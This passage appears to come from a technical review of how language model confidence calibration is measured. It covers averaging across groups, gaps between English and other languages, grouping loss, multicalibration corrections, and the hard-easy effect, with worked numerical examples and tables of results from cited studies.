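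The proposed remedy is to add up the token probabilities of all the sampled replies instead of looking for one dominant answer. Compared with scoring by agreement, this raised the AUROC for LLaMA-3.1-70B from 75.3% to 76.7% on the mix of all four kinds of question. It does not solve the calibration problem, because a sum over 20 replies can exceed 1. An evaluator can use the score to rank answers, but cannot treat it as a probability and compare it with accuracy.

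### Averaging over questions or over groups

An evaluator with results for several groups must decide how to combine them. Wang and colleagues compute each measure separately for each of six domains, then give the domains equal weight. They argue that pooling all the questions would let the easy domains, such as rivers and languages, hide poor calibration in the harder ones.

That argument applies to measures such as the AUROC and the ECE, which can change when questions from different groups are pooled. It matters much less for accuracy and mean confidence in MACE, because every domain contributes the same number of questions and averaging over questions therefore gives essentially the same result as averaging over domains.

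The choice affects every measure when groups differ in size. The model in the earlier example is perfectly calibrated in all 57 MMLU subjects, its confidences are near 0.7, and each calculation uses ten bins.

| Summary | Expected value |
|---|---|
| ECE of all questions pooled | 0.010 |
| Average subject ECE, weighted by number of questions | 0.069 |
| Average subject ECE, equal weight for each subject | 0.086 |

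All of this error is due to chance. Equal weights give the highest value because a subject with 100 questions counts as much as professional law. A paper that reported the first number for one model and the third for another could make the models look very different even if both were perfectly calibrated.

The weights also change how much real miscalibration in one subject affects the average. Professional law makes up 11% of MMLU's questions but is only one of 57 subjects. If a model were overconfident by 0.20 in law and calibrated everywhere else, law would add 0.022 to an average over questions but less than 0.004 to an average over subjects. The average over questions measures calibration on the benchmark's own mix of questions, while the average over subjects measures it for a user who is equally likely to ask about any subject, so neither is more correct in general.

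With signed gaps, an evaluator can estimate how much groups really differ by subtracting the spread that chance produces:

$$\text{real variance between groups} \approx \text{variance of the measured gaps} - \text{average squared standard error} .$$

If the result is near zero, the groups differ by no more than chance would produce.

### English and other languages

Zhou and colleagues' multilingual results suit this calculation because they use 1,000 MMMLU questions in every language. In the 14 languages other than English, LLaMA-3's overall gap ranged from 2 points of overconfidence in Yoruba to 19 points of underconfidence in Japanese, with a standard deviation of 5.7 points. Each gap has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the standard deviation after removing sampling error is about 5.5 points.

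Aya, the model built for many languages, had an average confidence of 76.9% on MMMLU, far above its accuracy in almost every language, including English. Using a single temperature for all languages therefore reduced its average ECE from 24.4 to 15.4 percentage points. For LLaMA-3, a single temperature raised average ECE from 22.4 to 23.4 points, as one might expect when languages need different corrections.

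Some of the reported difference between English and other languages comes from languages in which a model did no better than guessing. Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25%, but Mistral's accuracy was 0.1% in Bengali, DeepSeek's was 1.1% in Korean and Qwen2.5's was 2.0% in Yoruba. Scores this low suggest that the model's most likely token was usually not one of the four option letters. Zhou and colleagues warn against interpreting calibration where accuracy is at or below the guessing rate, but their averages include such languages. The last column below excludes those languages.

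| Model | English ECE | Average of 14 other languages | Average without languages at or below 25% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 | 4.6 | 23.1 | 22.1 (1 left out) |
| Aya | 20.7 | 26.8 | 26.8 (none) |
| Mistral | 23.9 | 34.2 | 25.8 (7 left out) |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8 | 21.2 | 19.2 (1 left out) |
| Phi | 20.5 | 27.1 | 23.8 (2 left out) |
| DeepSeek | 9.1 | 26.2 | 19.3 (4 left out) |

Mistral's disadvantage outside English shrinks from 10.3 points to 1.8, and Phi's falls by half. LLaMA-3's shrinks only slightly, and Aya's does not shrink.

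LLaMA-3's numbers also need care. The model's reported ECE in Chinese is 41.9 points, but ECE cannot exceed the average absolute difference between confidence and correctness, which is 36.1 points based on the paper's mean confidences for right and wrong answers. Its mean confidence in Chinese was 23.2%, although the highest of four probabilities that add up to 1 must be at least 25%. The confidences may be probabilities over the whole vocabulary, with some of the probability going to tokens other than the four answer letters. If so, part of LLaMA-3's apparent underconfidence outside English would come from the answer format. However, Zhou and colleagues found the same advantage for English with two other ways of scoring the options, on smaller samples of 200 questions per language.

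They also report that on Belebele, a reading test in 122 language variants, LLaMA-3 had better Brier scores in languages with more text on the web. ECE did not consistently follow this pattern. It was 13.4 points in German, where accuracy was 86.8%, but only 2.1 in Lao and 3.4 in Tsonga, where accuracy was about 33%. German still had a much better Brier score than Tsonga, 12.9 against 21.5 on a scale of 0 to 100.

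Qwen3 and Olmo3 show no clear difference in calibration between English and other languages. The ECE in English was 1.6 points lower for Qwen3 and 1.4 points higher for Olmo3, and the bootstrap intervals for English and other languages overlap for both models. Qwen3's developers trained it on text in 119 languages, compared with 29 for Qwen2.5, whose gap was 5.4 points. This fits the idea that training on more languages improves calibration across languages, although the two models also differ in other ways.

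The measured difference between languages can also depend on the source of confidence. On grade-school mathematics problems with written reasoning, LLaMA-3's ECE based on token probability was 18.9 points in English and 42.9 in other languages. When the model instead judged whether its proposed answer was correct, ECE was 11.0 in English and 12.6 in other languages. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the gap nearly disappears because the request for this judgment is always in English.

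### One agent behind a small pooled gap

*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* groups results by model instead of by question. The confidence comes from a separate predictor, which reads the beginning of a language model agent's attempt at a task and stops the attempt once it is at least 95% confident of success or of failure. The data are 4,989 attempts by ten models at 500 programming tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. For each model, the audit used a predictor trained only on attempts by the other nine.

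Across ten models, the predictor made 2,465 predictions of success, and its average confidence exceeded the actual success rate by only 0.019. For GPT-5 mini, the gap was 0.186 over 235 predictions. Weighted by number of predictions, this model accounts for more than 90% of the overall excess confidence. The gap for the other nine models together was about 0.002. The overall gap was small mainly because fewer than a tenth of the predictions were for GPT-5 mini, and to a lesser extent because errors of opposite sign canceled.

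Models succeed at different rates, which can create a gap when a predictor moves to a new model. The audit corrected for this using each model's actual success rate, which gave the pooled gap of 0.017 for success mentioned earlier. Three gaps stayed above 0.10: GPT-5 mini for success (0.142), and Claude Opus 4.5 (0.111) and Claude Opus 4.6 (0.105) for failure.

The evidence is much stronger for GPT-5 mini than for the two Claude models. Its uncorrected gap is about seven standard errors from zero. The Claude gaps are based on 61 and 41 predictions and are only two to two and a half standard errors from zero. They are also among the largest gaps across 20 combinations of model and prediction type.

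In a further test, the predictor was trained on eight of the ten models and applied to the other two, for all 45 possible pairs. Across the nine pairs that included GPT-5 mini, its corrected gap had a median of 0.138 and always had the same sign. These nine results reuse the same attempts by GPT-5 mini, so they mainly show that the gap did not depend on the choice of training models. Resampling the tasks gave an interval of 0.117 to 0.159, so the gap is also unlikely to be due to chance in which tasks were selected.

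Most models differed little from one another. The median difference between two models' corrected gaps was 0.018 for predictions of success and 0.039 for predictions of failure. Both were below 0.05, the audit's preset threshold for widespread differences. Reporting every model separately would have shown one clear problem and several small gaps.

The audit then looked for the same problems on TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with 15,889 attempts by 29 models. The predicted chance that GPT-5 mini would succeed never reached 95%, so there was no gap to measure. For Claude Opus 4.6, the gap on 45 predictions of failure was 0.062, with an interval from −0.109 to 0.256. That interval includes both perfect calibration and a gap larger than the one on SWE-bench.

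## Finding miscalibrated groups from data and testing them by correction

The audit of programming agents compared ten named models, so its groups did not depend on the results. An evaluator who does not know where a model's errors lie can instead search the data for groups of questions with large gaps between confidence and accuracy. This search will find large gaps even if the model is perfectly calibrated. Suppose such a model answers 10,000 questions with confidences near 0.7, and an evaluator divides them at random into 100 groups of 100. Each group's gap has a standard error of 0.046, and the largest of the 100 gaps will be about 0.13 on average.

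The remedy is to choose the groups using one sample of questions and measure their gaps on another. In the example, the worst group's gap on fresh questions averages zero.

### Correction as a test

An evaluator can also use the gap to correct the model's confidence and check whether the Brier score improves on fresh questions. Let $g$ be a group's true overconfidence and $\hat g$ the measured value, with standard error $s$. The correction subtracts $\hat g$ from every confidence in the group. On the questions used to measure $\hat g$, this lowers the group's Brier score by exactly $\hat g^2$, so the score improves even if the gap is pure chance. On fresh questions it changes the score by $(\hat g - g)^2 - g^2$. The expected changes are therefore

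$$-(g^2 + s^2) \;\text{ on the fitting questions,} \qquad s^2 - g^2 \;\text{ on fresh questions.}$$

The table applies this to a group of 100 questions with an accuracy near 0.7.

| True overconfidence | Change on fitting questions | Change on fresh questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.0021 | +0.0021 |
| 0.05 | −0.0046 | −0.0004 |
| 0.10 | −0.0121 | −0.0079 |

A correction helps on fresh questions only if the true gap is larger than the standard error of the estimated gap. If the model is calibrated and the evaluator picks the worst of 100 groups, the correction is larger and does more harm, raising that group's Brier score by about 0.016.

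Correcting each group separately also improves a model that is overconfident everywhere, so a lower Brier score doesn't prove that pooling hid miscalibration. The right comparison is with a single correction that ignores the groups. In the earlier test with 80% algebra and 20% history, the best single correction lowers the Brier score from 0.196 to 0.192, and separate corrections for the two subjects lower it to 0.186. Only the second improvement comes from the difference between subjects, and it equals the grouping loss of 0.0064.

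### Estimating grouping loss from a partition

Grouping loss, the variation in the true chance of a right answer among questions with the same confidence, can also be estimated without correcting anything. Perez-Lebel and colleagues divide the questions at each confidence level into regions and compare the regions' accuracies. With $a_p$ for the accuracy at confidence $p$, $a_{p,r}$ for the accuracy in region $r$ at that confidence, and $q$ for a question's true chance,

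$$\text{grouping loss} = \underbrace{\text{mean of }(a_{p,r}-a_p)^2}_{\text{explained by the regions}} + \underbrace{\text{mean of }(q-a_{p,r})^2}_{\text{left inside the regions}} .$$

The evaluator can estimate only the explained part, the lower bound mentioned earlier. In the paper's example, a classifier assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a set of people, 60% of whom have cancer. If everyone in one half has cancer and 20% of the other half do, the classifier is still calibrated, but the explained part is 0.16.

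Using more regions captures more of the variation but adds more chance error. Suppose 1,000 answers share one confidence level and each has a true chance of 0.7 of being correct, so there is no grouping loss. With ten equal regions, chance differences in measured accuracy would still produce an average estimate of 0.0019. With a hundred regions, the average would be 0.021, twice the grouping loss in the algebra and history example. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore use an estimator that corrects for this bias. They found grouping loss in pretrained image and language classifiers, especially on data that differed from the training data.

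### Ordinary recalibration leaves the grouping loss

Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, applied this method to models that generate answers. They asked for people's birth years, companies' founders and songs' composers, using about 10,000 facts of each kind from a knowledge base. They measured confidence as either a stated number or a score for how well a response agreed with other responses to the same question.

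A decision tree formed the groups from the model's internal representation of each question, splitting the questions to reduce the squared error of the confidences. Chen and colleagues then compared two corrections on the half of the data they had set aside for testing: a single isotonic regression for all questions and a separate one for each of the tree's eight groups.

The single correction nearly eliminated the calibration loss, but of the 17 combinations of model, confidence measure and question type, it raised the estimated grouping loss in 10, lowered it in six and left it unchanged in one. A correction that uses only the confidence cannot remove grouping loss, and it can add some if it merges confidence levels. The six reductions must therefore be artifacts of the estimates, which are lower bounds and depend on the bins.

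Correcting by group improved the Brier score over the single correction in all 17 cases, by 0.4% to 22%, with a median of 4%. The table shows four cases that use agreement as the confidence. The paper's Brier scores go above 100, apparently because they are summed over both possible outcomes and multiplied by 100, so the table divides them by 200.

| Model and questions | Original | One correction | Correction by group |
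|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, composers | 0.293 | 0.170 | 0.135 |
| LLaMA-13B, birth years | 0.322 | 0.155 | 0.133 |
| Mistral-7B, composers | 0.121 | 0.101 | 0.095 |
| Mistral-7B, birth years | 0.057 | 0.051 | 0.051 |

In all 17 cases, the single correction achieved at least 75% of the total improvement. Most of the recoverable error was therefore visible in the pooled results, although the rest was sometimes substantial.

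In the last row, correcting by group barely improved the Brier score, which is surprising because Chen and colleagues use the same model and questions to illustrate how pooling hides errors. Mistral-7B's reliability curve for birth years is close to the diagonal overall and satisfactory for American and French people, but very poor for Indian and Chinese people. Either the tree missed this difference between nationalities, or the difference affects too few answers to change the average score much.

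The method also has limits outside factual questions about people and things. Correcting by group did no better than the single correction on two sets of questions with open-ended answers, one of them medical.

### A learned map of overconfidence and underconfidence

A decision tree divides questions into a few separate groups, but errors may instead vary gradually from one kind of question to another. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, estimate a signed error for every question by averaging over similar ones:

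$$\hat\delta(x) = \frac{\sum_i K(x,x_i)\,(y_i-p_i)}{\sum_i K(x,x_i)} .$$

The weight $K$ is larger for questions that are closer to $x$. A negative value means overconfidence and a positive value means underconfidence.

The method uses a small neural network to learn which questions to treat as close to each other. The network maps the language model's internal representation of each question to new coordinates, and training arranges the questions so that the local averages of correctness minus confidence are as far from zero as possible. Without a constraint, the network could isolate every question, and each average would then cover only one answer. Training therefore penalizes any question whose neighbors have a total weight below 20. In a simulation with three clusters of inputs, one overconfident, one underconfident and one calibrated, the pooled reliability diagram looked nearly perfect,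 but the learned map had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then tested 12 base models, without instruction tuning and with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on MMLU, the harder MMLU-Pro, the medical exam questions of MedMCQA, and HH-RLHF, where the model predicts which of two responses a person preferred. They learned each map on 80% of the questions, chose its settings on 10% and tested it on the last 10%. They put questions with a mapped error beyond 0.05 into an overconfident or an underconfident group, depending on the direction of the error. They then measured how far the SmoothECE of the worse group exceeded that of the whole test set.

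This excess was at least 0.06 in 18 of the 48 combinations of model and dataset: seven on HH-RLHF, six on MMLU, three on MedMCQA and two on MMLU-Pro. The paper's text gives the average size of the worse group in these 18 cases as 41% of the test set, but the sizes listed in its appendix average about 26% and vary widely. The group for Gemma-3-1B on MMLU-Pro has an excess of 0.110 but contains only 0.7% of the test questions, or about eight, so its SmoothECE is probably mostly chance error.

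An excess shows that calibration is uneven, which can happen without errors canceling. If a model were overconfident by 0.20 on a quarter of the questions and calibrated on the rest, its pooled error would be about 0.05 and the excess about 0.15, even though no errors canceled. HH-RLHF gives clearer evidence of cancellation, because the pooled diagram for Qwen3-8B shows moderate miscalibration while the two groups from the map have much larger errors in opposite directions.

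To check whether chance could explain such results, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar shuffled the right and wrong labels in the data used for learning the map and repeated the whole search 20 times. They did this for six combinations that had shown moderate or large variation.

| Dataset and model | Excess error | Average excess after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Qwen3-8B | 0.135 | 0.063 |
| HH-RLHF, Ministral-3-14B | 0.117 | 0.000 |
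| HH-RLHF, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.083 | 0.040 |
| HH-RLHF, Ministral-3-3B | 0.049 | 0.000 |
| MMLU, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.124 | 0.025 |
| MedMCQA, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.084 | 0.000 |

In all six cases checked, the excess with real labels is well above the excess with shuffled labels. But for Qwen3-8B, the search reached the 0.06 threshold even with shuffled labels, so in some of the other 12 of the 18 cases, which were not checked, much of the excess could come from the search itself.

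Shuffling is also an imperfect comparison because it breaks the link between confidence and correctness. With shuffled labels, accuracy is the same at every confidence level, so the model looks overconfident where its confidence is high and underconfident where it is low. The map can learn this pattern, which may explain why it sometimes found groups after shuffling. The resampling test described earlier keeps the link, so it would fit the question better.

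Training with different random seeds produced similar maps, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.98. On test questions in the overconfident and underconfident groups, corrections based on the map consistently lowered SmoothECE. Isotonic regression and temperature scaling improved calibration overall, but they were less reliable in these groups and often worsened calibration on questions where it had been good.

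For Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Pro, the regions of the map contained questions from a mix of subjects, so measuring calibration by subject would miss part of the variation. In several model families, the variation increased with model size. The study covers only base models, so it is unknown whether either result holds for the instruction-tuned models that most people use.

### The multicalibration algorithm

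If the evaluator already has a list of groups, which may overlap, a multicalibration algorithm can correct them all. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that such a correction exists for any collection of large groups and is only slightly more complex than the description of the groups. The version that Detommaso and colleagues use for language models works as follows:

1. Round every confidence to a grid, such as multiples of 0.05.
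2. For each group and confidence level, compute the gap between confidence and accuracy. Square it and multiply by the share of all answers in that cell.
3. Add up these values for each group. If no group's total exceeds a tolerance $\alpha$, stop.
4. Otherwise, take the cell with the largest value and change its confidence to its accuracy.
5. Round again and return to step 2.

Apart from rounding, each change lowers the Brier score on the fitting data by the value of its cell. The score cannot fall below zero, so the process must end. Detommaso and colleagues give a limit of $4/\alpha^2$ rounds.

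In this example, a model states 80% confidence on every question of a test with four equal-sized parts. The groups are history, algebra, multiple-choice questions and written questions, and the tolerance is 0.0005.

| Part of the test | True chance | Start | After correcting subjects | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice history | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Written history | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
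| Multiple-choice algebra | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Written algebra | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Brier score | | 0.1600 | 0.1500 | 0.1475 |

The algorithm corrects the subjects first because their gaps of 0.10 are larger than the gaps of 0.05 between formats. History and algebra then have different confidences, so the algorithm can correct written history separately from written algebra, although neither combination is on the list of groups. With a tolerance of 0.002, it would have stopped after correcting the subjects.

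To use the result on new questions, the evaluator must keep the changes as well as the corrected confidences. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes storing these changes in a list and applying them one at a time to each new prediction.

Adding a group can make the final result worse. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) gives an example with three equally common cases. Their true chances of being correct are 1, 0 and 0.6, and their confidences start at 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. If the only group contains the first two cases, the algorithm corrects both, and the Brier score falls from 0.56 to 0.13. If the evaluator adds a group that contains all three, the correction with the largest value is to raise the two cases at 0.2 to their average accuracy of 0.8. All three cases then have a confidence of 0.8,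 and their errors largely cancel. With a tolerance of 0.2, the algorithm stops there, at a Brier score of 0.32. The paper proves that an added group can help only if it offers a more valuable correction at some step or is still miscalibrated at the end, but neither condition guarantees an improvement.

### Small gains from grouping by topic

In practice, the more common problem is that cells contain too few answers. Detommaso and colleagues therefore changed the algorithm in three ways. They enlarged the cells by correcting all answers above or below a confidence level together, fitted a two-parameter curve instead of a constant, and stopped when the Brier score on a separate validation sample no longer improved or the next cell was too small. Most of the benefit came from the larger cells.

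They tested these methods on six question sets with four language models, fitting on 80% of the questions and testing on the other 20%. They measured confidence with the true-or-false check described earlier and formed groups by clustering similar questions. The table gives average Brier scores. The last two columns show the scores for the better of two ordinary corrections and the better of two group-based ones. The second group-based correction adjusts only each group's average confidence.

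| Question set | Original | Basic algorithm | Best ordinary correction | Best group-based correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigBench | 0.324 | 0.259 | 0.244 | 0.242 |
| MMLU | 0.305 | 0.252 | 0.228 | 0.224 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.261 | 0.252 | 0.236 | 0.235 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.476 | 0.305 | 0.204 | 0.202 |
| MathQA | 0.377 | 0.190 | 0.173 | 0.173 |
| TriviaQA | 0.280 | 0.208 | 0.201 | 0.197 |

The basic algorithm did worse than both ordinary corrections on every set, as overfitting would produce. The improved versions did better than the ordinary corrections, but always by less than 0.005. Detommaso and colleagues emphasize that their methods ranked first, but the table also shows that ordinary correction achieved about 95% or more of the improvement on each set.

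The results by subject are similar. Averaged over 16 broad MMLU topics, the squared calibration error was 0.091 for the original confidences. Fitting one two-parameter curve to all questions reduced it to 0.027, and the improved group-based algorithm reduced it to 0.023. The models were miscalibrated in much the same way in most topics, so a correction that ignored topics removed most of the error within them.

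### Groups based on the written reasoning

Fedorova and colleagues got larger gains by adding groups that describe how the model reasoned. They tested Qwen3-8B, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and again used a true-or-false check to measure confidence. A second model, Gemma4-31B, read only the reasoning and answered ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or corrected an earlier claim. Each question defined a group. They formed the topic groups by clustering similar questions, which produced 39 clusters on MMLU.

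Correction by topic can leave miscalibrated groups within a topic. After this correction, the held-out computer-security questions with confidences between 70% and 80% had an average confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But the answers whose reasoning had treated several options as plausible had an average confidence of 75.6% and an accuracy of only 50.0%, while the other 53 answers had an average confidence of 76.4% and an accuracy of 90.6%.

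These percentages imply that the less accurate part contains 34 answers, 17 of them right. Its gap is about three standard errors from zero, and the other part's gap is about two and a half. Gaps this large would be strong evidence if the comparison had been chosen in advance, but it is an illustration from a study with 39 topics, ten properties and several confidence levels, so some gaps of this size would arise by chance. The Brier scores on all the held-out questions are a better test.

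| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Ordinary | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| By topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| By reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| By topic and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |
| Gain over topic alone | 11.3% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 4.5% |

Each set has between 2,900 and 4,200 held-out questions, and the standard errors of the corrected scores are about 0.004. Adding the reasoning groups to the topic groups lowered the Brier score on all four sets. It also lowered the score on all four when smaller models answered the ten questions, and when the groups were based only on the length of the reasoning and the frequency of phrases such as "perhaps" and "however". Ordinary correction still accounts for 65% to 86% of the total improvement.

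The same reasoning property was often associated with the same calibration error in different topics. In each of the six MMLU topics that the paper plots, answers with an initial confidence above 90% remained overconfident after ordinary correction if the reasoning expressed uncertainty, and underconfident if it did not. This explains how correcting by reasoning alone could improve calibration within topics on some question sets. On MMLU-Pro, it reduced the average squared calibration error within topics from 0.027 to 0.018, while correcting by topic reduced it to 0.015. On MMLU, the corresponding errors are all between 0.008 and 0.011. Chance could produce errors of about that size with 39 topics and ten bins, so these results do not show which correction is best.

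Whether these results show miscalibration or missing information depends partly on how miscalibration is defined. The true-or-false check is given the question and the answer but not the reasoning, so grouping answers by their reasoning adds evidence that the original confidence did not use. Any such evidence that predicts correctness will divide a calibrated set of answers into overconfident and underconfident parts. Fedorova and colleagues recognize this by distinguishing groups that need calibration for their own sake, such as medical questions, from groups that are useful only because they improve the predictions.

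A correction can also fail on a different set of questions. Fedorova and colleagues applied the corrections from each benchmark to the other three, which gives 12 combinations. Correcting by topic and reasoning beat correcting by topic alone in all 12, and beat the original confidences in 11. The exception was the correction from PopQA to MMLU for Qwen3-8B, which answers 21% of PopQA questions correctly and 83% of MMLU questions. That correction raised the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.269, and the topic-only correction raised it to 0.432. Testing on fresh questions from the same benchmark can therefore show whether a group's error is real, but not whether it will be the same for other users.

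### When correcting groups is unnecessary

Hansen, Devic and colleagues examined when correction by group is needed in a 2024 paper, *When Is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites experiments in which, on some benchmark tasks, models trained with an ordinary calibration method such as isotonic regression were better calibrated within groups than models trained on part of the data and then corrected by group on the rest. Holding out data for the correction leaves less for training, and the correction has to make up for that loss.

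There is also a theoretical reason to expect little need for correction. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) builds on the fact that multicalibrating a model can only lower its squared error, or any other proper loss, but makes the model more complex. Suppose a network already has nearly the lowest loss possible for its size, and a slightly larger network could include the correction for a group without doing much better. Then the original network cannot have a large calibration error on that group. Nakkiran and colleagues similarly argue that pretraining makes language models calibrated over the meanings of their answers.

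Both arguments apply only partly to language models. Correcting an existing model takes no data away from its training. The theory assumes a model trained to minimize loss on the same predictions that the evaluator scores, so it does not cover stated confidence or preference training. Base models that predict answer letters come closer to this assumption, but Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found uneven calibration in many of them.

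Whether correcting each group separately improves on ordinary recalibration often depends on the amount of labeled data. Each separately corrected cell adds an expected $a(1-a)/N$ to the Brier score on fresh questions, where $a$ is the accuracy in the cell and $N$ is the total number of fitting questions. With an accuracy near 0.7, correcting ten confidence levels on 1,000 questions adds 0.002. Correcting the same ten levels in each of 16 subjects adds 0.034, more than three times the grouping loss of 0.01 in the algebra and history example. If the subjects had a grouping loss of that size, an evaluator would need about 3,000 labeled questions before correcting every cell did better than ordinary recalibration.

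## Difficulty and the shift from underconfidence to overconfidence

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Language models show it too, so the same model can look overconfident on one test and underconfident on an easier one. It is difficult to tell whether this is a fault in the model, because evaluators usually call a question hard when someone has answered it wrongly, and the same wrong answers may then count as evidence of overconfidence.

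Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff drew attention to the effect in 1977. In the standard experiment, people choose between two answers to a general-knowledge question and state their confidence, from 50% to 100%. According to Juslin, Winman and Olsson's *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (2000), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that people were overconfident on sets of questions where they got less than about 75% right and underconfident on easier sets.

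### Trick questions

One explanation is that experimenters choose misleading questions. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, argued that people who don't know an answer rely on a cue, and that their confidence matches how often the cue works in everyday life. Someone asked which of two German cities is larger might pick the one with a team in the top soccer league. Among pairs of large West German cities in which only one had such a team, that city was the larger 91% of the time, so 91% confidence would be right for randomly chosen pairs of this kind. If experimenters favor pairs on which the cue fails, accuracy falls but confidence stays the same.

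To test this, they drew 25 cities at random from the 65 in West Germany with more than 100,000 inhabitants and asked 80 students about all 300 pairs. Mean confidence was 70.8% and accuracy was 71.7%. On 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, the same students averaged 66.7% confidence but only 52.9% accuracy.

The two sets also differed in content, so Gigerenzer and colleagues picked 50 city pairs that were as hard for the students as the general-knowledge questions. The students were overconfident on these pairs too. An experimenter can therefore produce overconfidence on city questions by choosing the ones that many people get wrong.

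Griffin and Tversky objected in 1992 that the random city pairs were easier than the general-knowledge questions, so the hard-easy effect could explain the difference without any trick questions. Juslin and colleagues addressed this by reviewing 95 sets of questions selected by experimenters and 35 sampled at random. Mean confidence was 73% for both kinds of set, but accuracy was 64% on the selected sets and 72% on the random ones. Among hard sets matched for accuracy, which averaged 65%, overconfidence was 10 percentage points on the selected sets and 5 on the random ones. Selection therefore mattered even at equal difficulty, but it did not account for all the overconfidence on hard sets.

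### How random error produces both patterns

*Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) addresses an apparent contradiction between two lines of research. Studies that averaged people's stated probabilities at each objective probability generally found underconfidence, while calibration studies, which calculate accuracy at each stated probability, generally found overconfidence. Random error in the stated probabilities can produce both results from the same data.

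Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. Its true chance of being right is 0.5 on half of them and 0.9 on the other half. It reports the correct chance 75% of the time and the other value 25% of the time.

| Group | Answers | Mean report | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report of 0.9 | 500 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Report of 0.5 | 500 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| True chance of 0.9 | 500 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
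| True chance of 0.5 | 500 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Of the 500 answers reported at 0.9, 375 have a true chance of 0.9 of being right and 125 have a true chance of 0.5. The model is expected to get 337.5 + 62.5 = 400 of them right, so its accuracy is 0.8 and it looks overconfident on this group. Of the 500 answers with a true chance of 0.9, 375 are reported at 0.9 and 125 at 0.5. Their mean report is 0.8, so the model looks underconfident on this group. Over all 1,000 answers, mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.7.

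The first two rows measure calibration in the usual sense, and the last two show a hard-easy effect. Correcting the miscalibration in the first two rows makes the hard-easy effect larger. If the model reported 0.8 instead of 0.9 and 0.6 instead of 0.5, it would be perfectly calibrated. But its mean report would then be 0.75 on the easy questions, which is underconfident by 0.15, and 0.65 on the hard ones, which is overconfident by 0.15.

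The same is true of any calibrated model that does not know the true chance $q$ for every question. If $p$ is its confidence, calibration means that the average of $q$ at each confidence level is $p$, so the covariance of $p$ and $q$ equals the variance of $p$. A straight line fitted to overconfidence against the true chance then has the slope

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(p-q,\,q)}{\operatorname{Var}(q)} = -\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)-\operatorname{Var}(p)}{\operatorname{Var}(q)} .$$

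For a calibrated model, the difference between the two variances is the grouping loss, which is never negative. The slope is therefore zero only if the model's confidence equals the true chance on every question. In the example, the variances of $q$ and $p$ are 0.04 and 0.01 after the correction, and the slope is −0.75. Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, derived general conditions for the effect and concluded that all types of judges almost always show it. The effect alone is therefore weak evidence of a fault in judgment.

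### When wrong answers define difficulty

Any model looks overconfident on the questions it got wrong. If an evaluator labels exactly those questions hard and the rest easy, a perfectly calibrated model that states 80% confidence on every question looks overconfident by 80 points on the hard questions and underconfident by 20 points on the easy ones.

Repeating the questions reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose a model answers each question ten times, with 80% confidence and an 80% chance of being right each time. By chance, it will get seven or fewer right on about 32% of the questions. Its average accuracy on those questions is 65%, so it looks overconfident by 15 points. If the evaluator tests those questions in ten new runs, accuracy returns to 80% and the overconfidence disappears.

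A milder version of this effect appears in comparisons between subjects. Suppose a model states 70% on every question and has a 70% chance of being right in every subject. In a subject with 100 questions, accuracy has a standard error of nearly 5 points. If the model happens to get 65% right, the subject looks harder than average and the model looks overconfident by 5 points. If it gets 75% right, the subject looks easier and the model looks underconfident. A plot of overconfidence against accuracy is a straight line with a slope of −1, even though the subjects do not differ. This happens because the same accuracy, with the same chance error, enters both quantities, which Juslin and colleagues call linear dependency.

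They describe a remedy from a 1999 study by Klayman and colleagues: divide the questions into two halves, then measure difficulty on one half and overconfidence on the other. They also corrected for the ends of the confidence scale. Someone who is certain cannot state more than 100%, so any error in the stated number lowers it. On a two-choice question, someone who is guessing cannot state less than 50%, so any error raises it. They estimated that these errors alone would produce 6 points of overconfidence where accuracy is 50% and 6 points of underconfidence where it is 100%.

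The table shows the slope of overconfidence against accuracy in 17 of their own random samples of questions. A slope of −0.63 means that overconfidence falls by 6.3 points for every 10-point rise in accuracy.

| Correction | Slope | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.63 | ±0.31 |
| Ends of the scale | −0.41 | ±0.31 |
| Separate halves | −0.42 | ±0.27 |
| Both | −0.20 | ±0.27 |

After both corrections, the effect was no longer statistically significant. But a slope of nearly −0.5 is still within the margin of error, and Juslin and colleagues caution that errors in the two corrections may add up. Their results show that artifacts produce much of the effect when people answer general-knowledge questions, but do not rule out that some of it is real.

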